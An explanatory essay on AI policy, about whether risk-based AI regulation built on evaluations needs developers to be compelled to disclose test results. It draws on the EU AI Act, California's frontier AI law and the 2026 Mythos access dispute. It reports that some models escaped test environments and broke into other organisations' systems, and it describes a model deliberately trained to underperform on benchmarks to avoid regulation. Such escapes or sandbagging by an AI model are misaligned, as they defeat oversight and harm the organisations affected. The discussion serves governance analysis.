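# Whether AI governance based on evaluations can work without mandated developer disclosure

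## The question and the argument behind it

Governments increasingly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by risk, requiring more of developers whose models are more dangerous. Officials judge that danger largely through evaluations, which are systematic tests or assessments of a model's abilities, behaviour, risks or social effects. Developers run many of these tests themselves before outsiders can use the model, and they choose what to publish unless a law requires more. Some researchers conclude that such regulation needs laws compelling developers to disclose what they know. Others put more trust in voluntary arrangements and outside testing.

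A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. In April the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by its account could find security flaws better than most humans. Fearing large-scale cyberattacks, Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it only to twelve large US technology companies and another 40 unnamed organisations. European officials had to assess the model from outside, without access to any findings Anthropic had not published. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight European national cybersecurity agencies that spoke to Politico, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not yet managed to run the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had already tested Mythos and published an assessment.

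By May the European Commission, the EU's executive, had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still could not say whether it would get access. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Late that month Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and months of wrangling over the type and scope of access followed. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The UK institute did not get it either, according to a person familiar with the matter.

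The case is weaker evidence for mandatory disclosure than it looks. During the talks the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos, and ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a German news overview, attributes the months of delay to a temporary US export stop, which an EU official conceded could happen again. A European disclosure duty would not have lifted that restriction. The episode does show that a regulator without its own source of evidence depends on permission from the developer and sometimes from the developer's government.

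### Basic terms

Evaluations come in several kinds. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so results for different models can be compared. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to provoke bad behaviour. In an uplift study, testers measure how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. An evaluation is first-party if the developer tests its own model and third-party if anyone else tests it. For example, Anthropic's testing of Mythos was first-party, and the UK institute's was third-party.

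A risk-based law ties a developer's duties to the risk that officials attribute to its model or to how the model is used. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk".

Much of the evidence comes from company documents, including system cards, also called model reports, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. System cards grew out of academic proposals, and *Silent Updates* (2026) traces their development from datasheets for datasets to model cards and then system cards. These documents matter because few people run their own tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe that policymakers and users commonly rely on the results developers report, partly because reading a table needs no computing power.

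A safety framework is the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) calls it a "Safety and Security Framework" and requires it to set out who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement in detail. The developer makes commitments in the framework and reports what it then did in the system card. An outsider can compare the two, but the comparison is only as reliable as the developer's report.

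### Publishing, reporting, inspection and audit

People who call for "transparency" from AI developers may want any of four things.

Publishing gives information to everyone. A developer does this when it posts a system card on the day it releases a model.

Reporting gives information to a regulator, often in confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026 when they answered formal requests for information from the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report that draws on Bloomberg, the Commission was still assessing the answers in December. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose some information about models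 they use only in-house in public system cards, and some in the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU require.

Inspection puts the model itself in an outsider's hands, as when ENISA began running its own tests on Mythos 5.

An audit checks a developer's conduct, for example by comparing its internal test logs with the tests it promised in its safety framework. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely, for any formal evaluation of a model, whether or not the auditor holds the developer to a stated rule.

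These arrangements provide different information, so a developer can satisfy one without providing what the others require. ENISA can measure what Mythos 5 does in ENISA's tests, but it cannot learn from running the model what Anthropic's staff found and left out of their account, or how much electricity the training took. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test it promised and still learn little about whether the tests were any good. European lawmakers gave the AI Office separate powers for this reason, or at least with this effect. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, explains that the AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if they fall short, evaluate the model.

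Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give information to the public, a regulator or business customers. Compelled access is a legal power that lets a regulator or its experts examine the model. A law can contain either without the other.

### What it means for a framework to work

Whether governance based on evaluations "can work" depends on the job that someone wants it to do.

One job of evaluation-based governance is to sort models correctly by risk, so that strict duties apply to dangerous models and few apply to harmless ones. If officials sort a model wrongly, they either miss a danger or burden a developer needlessly. Sorting requires sound evaluation results on the relevant abilities, but only the officials need to see them for this purpose.

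Detecting breaches takes different evidence, about what the company did and when. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. After those disclosures, the Commission made plans for formal investigations, which Newsit expects it to open in December or January. In this case the companies came forward, but a framework that catches only what developers admit to would be bad at detecting breaches, however well it sorted models.

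The remaining job is to let buyers and the public judge for themselves. A hospital choosing a product needs public information that it can compare across vendors and check in some way. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines the voluntary fact sheets that vendors supply when public bodies vet AI products, and finds that they can appear transparent without letting the reader verify anything.

A framework may meet one of these standards and fail another. If regulators read every internal test result in confidence, they might sort models well and catch most breaches, but a hospital's purchasing office would learn nothing. If universities published excellent tests of racial bias in every major chatbot, buyers would benefit, but officials might not notice that a developer had skipped a biosecurity test. Anyone who says that a framework does or does not need mandated disclosure should therefore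 specify which job the framework is meant to do and which of the four arrangements the mandate would impose.

### The argument in five claims

The case for compulsion comes down to five claims.

1. Lawmakers and regulators act on evaluation evidence when they decide what a developer must do.
2. Developers alone hold part of that evidence.
3. Without compulsion, developers do not release enough of it.
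4. No other source, such as outside testing or negotiated access, can replace what they keep back.
5. Compulsion would supply the missing evidence in a form that people can use.

Reuel and colleagues recently made this argument with empirical evidence, in a study published in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, and interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. Their reasoning is similar to the list above. They argue that governance now depends on evaluations, and that only developers can report with authority on the origin of training data, the labour of content moderators, costs, infrastructure and similar matters. Developers give these disclosures low priority unless product adoption or legal compliance depends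 on them. The researchers conclude that policymakers should mandate transparency, but they do not treat a mandate as enough by itself. They also ask for stronger independent evaluation and for shared infrastructure to pool its results.

The study covers social effects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost and labour. It leaves out developers' joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK institute, because those concern other dangers, such as biosecurity. But the duties that governments impose for the most capable models mainly concern those other dangers. A developer that doesn't report energy use may still report on hacking or weapons, so extending the conclusion to those dangers requires separate evidence for claims 2 and 3.

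Claims 1 to 4 together support the statement that a mandate is necessary. If no law compels developers to disclose, they withhold part of the evidence, nobody else can supply it, and officials who rely on evaluations have to decide without it. The argument fails if any one of the claims is false.

Claim 1 would weaken if officials could sort models by something observable from outside, such as what people use them for, because they would then need test results less. Claim 2 holds for only some kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to a chatbot can measure its bias by questioning it, but they can't find out that way how much the workers who labelled its training data earned.

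The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for claim 3. OpenAI's unprompted offer of GPT-5.5 Cyber counts against it. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's break-ins, and that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is a fairly direct instance of the gap that claim 3 describes, though it is one news report about two companies, and a regulator that had just gained the power to fine may set a high bar for sufficiency.

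Claims 2 and 4 are easy to confuse because both concern information that outsiders lack. Claim 2 is about who has the information, and claim 4 is about whether anyone can manage without it. The UK institute could learn about Mythos's hacking skills without Anthropic's internal results by running its own tests to answer much the same question. Such tests can substitute for the developer's results only while the developer grants access, and the institute reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1.

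The conclusion that a mandate is the remedy also depends on claim 5, because compulsion could be necessary and still yield too little. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls transparency "a weak governance instrument" that stronger instruments nonetheless depend on. Someone who accepts claims 1 to 4 but rejects claim 5 should be more pessimistic than either side of the usual debate, since on that view neither voluntary disclosure nor a disclosure law will make governance based on evaluations work. The remaining options would be compelled access, audits, or regulation that relies less on test results.

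Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, from developers and outside testers, for how fully they explained the circumstances of the evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.35 for describing the testers' access to the model and their resources, and 0.15 for describing how sponsors had chosen and paid the testers. Readers of such reports cannot tell how far to trust the results, and a law that simply required more reports might produce more with the same gaps. *Disclosure or Marketing?* hypothesizes that similar limits affect other schemes in which companies answer open-ended questions about their systems, though its evidence on fact sheets does not test this.

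Regulators also need the competence to use the evidence. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher quoted by ZDFheute, thinks the responsible unit of the AI Office needs many more people and more technical expertise. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences how the EU enforces its rules.

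## How risk-based AI laws use evaluation results

Claim 1 was that lawmakers and regulators use evaluation evidence to decide what a developer must do. The EU's AI Act is a good test of this claim because evaluation evidence can play a role at four points: when officials classify models, when developers judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, when providers of sensitive products certify them for sale, and when companies build products on other companies' models. The evidence matters a great deal at some of these points but surprisingly little at others.

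### Classifying a model

The Act's "systemic risk" class is meant for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials are supposed to evaluate these capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks. Because the legal test compares models with one another, applying it requires results for several models. The European Commission expects the threshold to change as capabilities increase, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

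In practice the sorting starts from the amount of computation used in training, which can be estimated without testing the model. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. Under Recital 111, which explains part of the Act's reasoning, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. The Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but prefers it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission can move the threshold or add benchmarks, but the July 2026 text of Article 51 still contained only the 10^25 figure.

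The Commission can also put a model in the class by its own decision. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, beginning with the number of parameters (the values set during training), the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output. Benchmark results and the number of users come later. For a closed model, most of the technical facts would have to come from the developer.

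General ability may be the wrong measure for classifying models. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a model with middling general scores could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren would add tests for specific harms as a further trigger for classification, which would then depend much more on evaluations than it does now. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature but those for harmful manipulation still at an early stage.

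### Judging the risk

Article 55 requires the developer of a model in the class to evaluate it, including by red-teaming (termed "adversarial testing"), and then to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission interprets these duties as applying throughout the model's life, from the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities.

Knowing that a model took 10^25 operations to train doesn't show whether it can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, or whether its safeguards would prevent that. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish risk assessment from evaluation, which people often conflate. An organisation uses a risk assessment to decide which harms matter and how much of them it will accept, and an evaluation to find out whether the failures happen, how often and under what conditions. They argue that a risk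 assessment without an evaluation is largely a declaration.

Officials are already following up on this evidence. According to the legal commentary on Mondaq, the AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, covered independent external evaluations of models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Claim 1 is well supported for this part of the Act.

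### High-risk products and the firms that build them

The Act has separate rules for AI systems it classes as "high-risk" because they are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and border control. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) lists requirements for risk management, testing and data quality (Articles 9 and 10), and for information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness (Articles 13 to 15).

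Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. For most sensitive uses, Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment without an outside body. So a company selling software that ranks job applicants chooses the metric, picks the passing score, runs the test and signs the declaration of conformity. Outside certifiers are required for some biometric systems and for many products, such as medical devices, that already needed them.

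The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The stated reason was to allow time for harmonised standards, the technical specifications that tell companies how to meet the requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). So for high-risk systems, claim 1 describes what the law will require, and nobody can yet observe how officials will use evaluation results.

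Many of these products will run on a general-purpose model that another company made. The seller of the applicant-ranking software can test the finished product on sample applications, but it didn't train the model and may not know its weaknesses. The Commission says model developers must document their models for "downstream" firms because those firms need to understand a model both to build on it and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of that documentation, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, formats and training data. The list doesn't expressly include test results, though the developer has a general duty to make the model's capabilities and limitations understandable. The Act gives downstream firms a weaker claim to evaluation evidence than it gives the AI Office.

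### Laws that enforce the developer's own text

The US state laws instead rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they test for those capabilities, and what safeguards they apply when a model reaches a threshold. New York's law has the same basic structure.

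The California law defines the catastrophe it is meant to prevent as, roughly, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. But it lets the company decide which test results would indicate that a model might contribute to one.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to restrict any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company runs an uplift study, for which it chooses the participants, tasks and length, and it decides what "substantial" means. If novices with the model do only slightly better than those without it, the company can keep its promise without restricting the model. A weaker study might therefore let the company leave a model unrestricted when a better study would have shown that it gives substantial help.

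A law of this type depends even more on the developer's tests than the AI Act does, because the developer both writes the threshold and produces the measurement that officials compare with it. In the EU, developers write safety frameworks too, but the Commission can reject a developer's reasoning about risk as inadequate. A California official who thinks the threshold is too high has little to enforce, since the company has done what it said it would.

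The state approach is defensible because courts can judge whether a company broke a written promise more easily than whether a biosecurity test was good enough, and a company can update its framework faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The drawback is that a company can limit its obligations by making few promises.

### A model trained on 3×10^25 operations

If a company plans to train a language model using 3×10^25 operations, that is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of the state threshold.

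In the EU, the company's duties start before training. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification must include the estimate to two significant figures, here 3.0×10^25, and the method used.

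Every provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A language model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations. If a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking.

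In California the same model falls outside the definition of a frontier model, however rich the company is, so the company needn't write a framework for it or test it for catastrophic risks. But California also counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. If the company used more than another 7×10^25 operations to train the model further, the total would exceed 10^26 and the state duties would begin.

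If the company thinks the EU presumption is wrong for its model, perhaps because it trained inefficiently and got a mediocre result, it can send arguments with its notification. The Commission puts the burden of evidence on the company, which has to include what it knows about the model's abilities, including actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. If training hasn't started, the scores can only be forecasts, extrapolated for instance from smaller models. Few people outside the company could make such a forecast, and fewer could check it.

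The Commission doesn't accept safeguards that the developer has built or plans to build as a reason for a model to leave the class, since in its view the risk is still there and the developer still has to manage it. Filing arguments doesn't suspend the company's duties, which continue unless the Commission accepts its case. The company must notify again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to be substantially incomplete or misleading.

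This procedure gets companies to submit evidence without requiring it, because a company that submits nothing keeps the extra duties. But a company that contests the presumption has an incentive to submit the evidence that makes its model look weakest.

The Commission has published no fixed formula for weighing benchmark scores. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked one out for the Joint Research Centre. They took scores for more than 30 models on four public benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. Their formula takes each score as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the four results and subtracts 5.25. The weights are:

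| Benchmark | What it contains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice knowledge questions | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | very hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | difficult mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 1.98 |

The reference model is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scores 0.99. A model that scores higher would count as having high-impact capabilities.

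If the company reports 66% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 80% on HumanEval, the formula gives about 0.57, well below the threshold. If the model could actually get 55% on GPQA-diamond, but the company had prompted it badly or trained it to underperform, the true score would be about 1.00, just over the threshold. A difference of 13 percentage points on one benchmark would determine whether the company had to evaluate the model for systemic risk.

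To address this problem, Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban developers from training on the test questions to raise or lower their scores. They would also let the regulator's result override the developer's if officials got much better performance with the same method. They note that customers see low scores as a sign of a poor product, which discourages developers from deliberately scoring low. That is probably true for a company selling a flagship model, and less so for one that wants to get out of a costly legal category. The proposal isn't law, and its details date quickly. The researchers recommended updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and already suspected that HumanEval had become too easy to separate the leading models.

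### Laws that need no evaluation

The example also supports an objection to claim 1. The company's EU duties began with a compute estimate, and California's law didn't apply to it because of another compute estimate. Lawmakers can also base duties on revenue, as California does, or on the type of use, as the EU does for hiring software. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since a bias that hardly matters in an obscure model may matter a lot in a popular one. Officials can apply all of these triggers without testing a model. If these triggers are enough, governments could regulate by risk and ignore most of what developers find in their tests.

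Compute thresholds determine which developers a law covers, while evaluations determine whether a model's risk is acceptable. Two companies might each train a model with 3×10^25 operations and owe the EU the same duties. If one model readily writes working attack code and the other can't, the first company has to do far more to meet its duty to reduce risk, and telling the models apart requires tests. A government could avoid relying on tests by requiring identical safeguards for every model above the threshold, but it would then burden developers of harmless models and miss small models with dangerous skills. Vanschoren warns against both errors, labelling models too broadly and too narrowly.

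Officials also depend on developers to apply some of the triggers in these laws. Anyone can see that a product ranks job applicants, and listed companies publish their revenue, but the training compute figure comes from the company that trained the model.

The objection does hold for duties that apply regardless of test results. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to disclose that they are automated and deepfakes to carry labels. A developer's duty to publish a summary of its training content doesn't depend on how capable or dangerous the model is.

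Outright bans are the clearest case of rules that apply regardless of evaluation results. The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't escape this ban by showing that its system is accurate. Lawmakers did consider scientific evidence when they wrote the ban, and Mukundan and colleagues note that one of the Act's recitals cites the scientific limitations of such systems. But officials who enforce the ban need to know only what the system does and where it operates.

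A newer ban is partly an exception. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU that are meant to create child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Proving that purpose requires no benchmark. But the ban also covers systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" against such content, and a company selling a general image generator would presumably defend its measures with evaluation results showing how often testers got past them.

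### What counts as an adequate evaluation

The AI Act relies heavily on evaluations but contains very little about how to do them. Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without naming any. Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Under Article 55(2), a developer that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess.

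El Filali and Bedar find the same pattern in the United States. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST, calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not specify how much testing is enough. Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI evidence in the agency's regulatory decisions ties that evidence to the context of use and sets no fixed performance levels. El Filali and Bedar think regulators deliberately leave these details open because testing methods change quickly and detailed rules would soon be out of date. As a result, developers largely define the duty they have to meet.

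The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It calls for evaluations that are scientifically rigorous, target particular risk scenarios and match the model's expected use. EU law also requires any evaluation that officials demand to be proportionate, meaning that it must be informative enough to be useful, no more burdensome than an equally informative alternative, and not excessive for what it reveals. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), whose authors include AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity, concludes that there is no clear scientific method for applying these conditions to AI.

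Mougan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of choosing a proportionate test with the risk that an attacker uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, evaluators show the model the code that contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and is highly realistic, but appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues find that each could be the proportionate choice, depending on how much certainty officials want, and that the decision requires a value judgement as well as data. One option they suggest is to start with the cheap test and demand harder ones only if there are signs of higher risk.

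A model's failure on HonestCyberEval is reassuring because the test makes the task easier than it would be for a real attacker, but officials learn little about real attacks if the model succeeds. How much any of these tests can reveal also depends on the tools the developer gave the model and the number of tasks it ran. An official needs all of these details to judge a claim that a model showed no worrying ability to find software flaws, but the Act's general wording on evaluation doesn't specify which of them a developer must record.

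## Evidence that only developers hold

Claim 2 is that only developers hold some of the evidence. Testing it requires sorting the evidence by who can obtain it. Anyone can collect some of it by using a released model (public testing). Some requires special access, such as to the model's internal workings or to a version without safeguards. The rest is in the developer's records of how staff built, tested and used the model, which testing the model would not reveal.

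Many kinds of evidence fall partly under each heading:

| Subject | Public testing | Special access | Developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in outputs | How the released model treats different groups | How it behaves without filters | Bias tests the company ran and changes it made |
| Memorised personal data | Some leaks | A more thorough search | Whose data the company collected |
| Dangerous abilities | What the model does despite its safeguards | What it can do with safeguards off | Results from before release |
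| In-house models | Almost nothing | Their abilities | Their existence and what staff use them for |
| Training data | Passages the model repeats | More such passages | Sources and filtering |
| Energy use | Rough estimates | Little more | Meter readings, location, failed runs |
| Data labellers' pay | Nothing | Nothing | Contracts, headcounts, wages |
| Unreported tests | Nothing | Whether a new test agrees with published ones | Which tests staff ran, and the results |

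### What anyone can test

Bias is the easiest risk to test without the developer's help. A researcher can send a chatbot a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then count how often its verdict changes. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly than developers did. But researchers can repeat a test only while the developer keeps the same version of the model available.

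Leaks of memorised personal data are harder to rule out. Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so if a model without web access prints a stranger's real home address, the researcher has found a leak. But if 3,000 prompts produce no leak, the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind would cause one. (With no failures in n tries, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by n.) A model that received 100 million such prompts could still leak about 100,000 times, and a cleverer prompt might cause leaks more often.

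Reuel and colleagues attribute the scarcity of privacy reporting partly to a lack of reliable methods. Developers may therefore have few reliable results themselves, and a law requiring them to disclose those results might reveal very little.

### What requires special access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access for outside testers. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see all of its internal activity.

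Special access matters most for testing dangerous abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. Suppose a released model answers 4 of 100 expert questions about growing a pathogen. It may be able to answer only those four, or it may be able to answer 70 while its safeguards block the other 66. The public sees the same score in both cases, but the second model is far more dangerous if an attacker gets past the safeguards. To tell the two apart, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and they need the filters turned off.

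A developer's published results can be similarly ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers report results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if an attacker bypassed them.

Anyone can rerun a published benchmark on a released model, but the developer may have based its decision to release on tests of an earlier version with different safeguards. An outsider who finds a danger a month after release is too late to affect that decision.

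These limits apply mostly to closed models. Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then study its internal workings or train it to stop refusing requests. Even then, the developer's records stay private.

### Why outsiders depend on permission

A closed model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, and the developer decides which versions outsiders can use, how many requests they can send and which internal signals they can see. Limits on requests can stop testers from collecting enough responses for a statistically sound result. Outsiders can't avoid these limits by building a copy, because training one costs too much.

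*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. None documented access to a pre-release version or the internal workings of a proprietary model, so their evidence came after developers had decided to release. In the Uhura project, an African research community designed a benchmark but needed OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial interfaces to run it on the companies' models, with free credits from OpenAI.

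Projects in which African researchers controlled the design but not the computing, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample of twelve projects is also small, and scarce resources explain some of the pattern. But Adan and colleagues found a similar division in three joint tests by government AI safety institutes, most of them from rich countries. Canada's institute translated, annotated and analysed test material, but the published reports don't show it running a model in any of the three.

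Better-funded evaluators also need the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced models is often limited to black-box testing and dependent on the developer's discretion. In 2025 the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Testers with only a few days can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

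### What only the records show

If a company uses a model only in-house, officials may not know that it exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which officials need facts about such a model's training compute, abilities and uses to show that a law covers it, but can't demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies. Charnock and colleagues, in a separate paper on in-house models, ask developers to disclose capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. An inspector who ran such a model could measure its capabilities and test some safeguards, but would not learn what staff use it for or who supervises them.

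Unreported tests are the clearest example of evidence that only developers hold. Suppose a company runs five uplift studies with different designs. One shows that the model gives novices substantial help with a weapon, and the company publishes the other four. An outsider who repeats a published study gets the same reassuring result and has no reason to suspect an omission. Only a full list of the studies would reveal it. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. This is better than nothing, but an evaluator given only an assurance has to take the developer's word for its internal results.

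Developers are also mostly the only ones who know what is in their training data. If a model recites a page of a novel, the novel was probably in its training data, but a tester can't tell from this how much material on dangerous biology got past the developer's filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they share about data, including intellectual property, competition and model security.

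Claim 2 is too strong for pay and working conditions. Data labellers and the contractors who hired them know what the labellers earned, so a journalist can learn a lot without the developer's help. But interviews at one contractor don't show how typical its conditions are. Reuel and colleagues note that to find this out, researchers need the developer to disclose how many labellers worked on which tasks and in which countries.

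Officials sometimes need records even when they have access to the model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines court disputes in which companies hold internal documents and usage logs that the other side lacks. It concludes that access to a model or its data isn't enough to establish how the system behaves. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice, for example, may need the log of that conversation, because the same model might answer differently when an expert later asks it the same question.

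### An estimate of carbon emissions

Developers also hold records of their energy use, but outsiders can try to calculate it. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming et al., 2026) estimates training emissions by multiplying the number of operations by the energy each operation takes and the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. The energy figure accounts for cooling and time lost to restarts.

Assume that a hypothetical model took 5×10^25 operations to train, five times the EU threshold, and that the data centre performed 5×10^11 useful operations per joule, overheads included. The run then used:

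5×10^25 ÷ 5×10^11 = 10^14 joules, or about 28 GWh

Assume also that the data centre might be on a very clean grid that emits 20 g of CO2 per kWh, or on one that burns mostly coal and emits 700 g:

- At 20 g per kWh, the run emits about 560 tonnes.
- At 700 g per kWh, it emits about 19,400 tonnes.

The undisclosed location alone changes the emissions estimate 35-fold, and better information about the chips would not reduce that ratio. When the location is unknown, Wang and colleagues use the world average of 445 g, which gives about 12,400 tonnes for this run. That is 22 times too high if the data centre is on the clean grid and a third too low if it is on the coal grid. Outsiders often know at least the country, but US grid regions still differ more than fivefold in carbon intensity, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026).

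Researchers have to make guesses like these about real models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses the average US energy mix for OpenAI's GPT-4 because the model's developers work in the United States. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports an estimate of 3,088 tonnes for training GPT-4, while *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) cites one of 9,700 tonnes. Location is probably only one reason for the difference, since such estimates also vary in what they count.

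Knowing where a model was trained isn't enough to estimate its emissions either. xAI trained Grok 4 at a data centre in Memphis that relied on natural gas, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, could use a known carbon figure for the electricity. But it had to infer the amount of computing largely from xAI's public statements, which it says are often vague. It estimated that training used 310 GWh and emitted about 154,000 tonnes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes, less than half.

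Sometimes the developer doesn't know where the data centre it uses is located. One person told Reuel and colleagues that some companies that rent out computing power "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". A disclosure law would have to cover the data centre's operator as well as the developer to get this information.

These estimates also leave out most of the work that precedes a final training run. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), two of whom work at the Allen Institute for AI, measured this work for the institute's Olmo 3 models in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Experiments, failed runs and other development took 82% of the computing time, so figures for the final runs alone would understate the impact about fivefold. If development took the same share of the hypothetical project above, the project would have used roughly 150 GWh rather than 28. An outsider could not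 have measured that share by examining the finished model.

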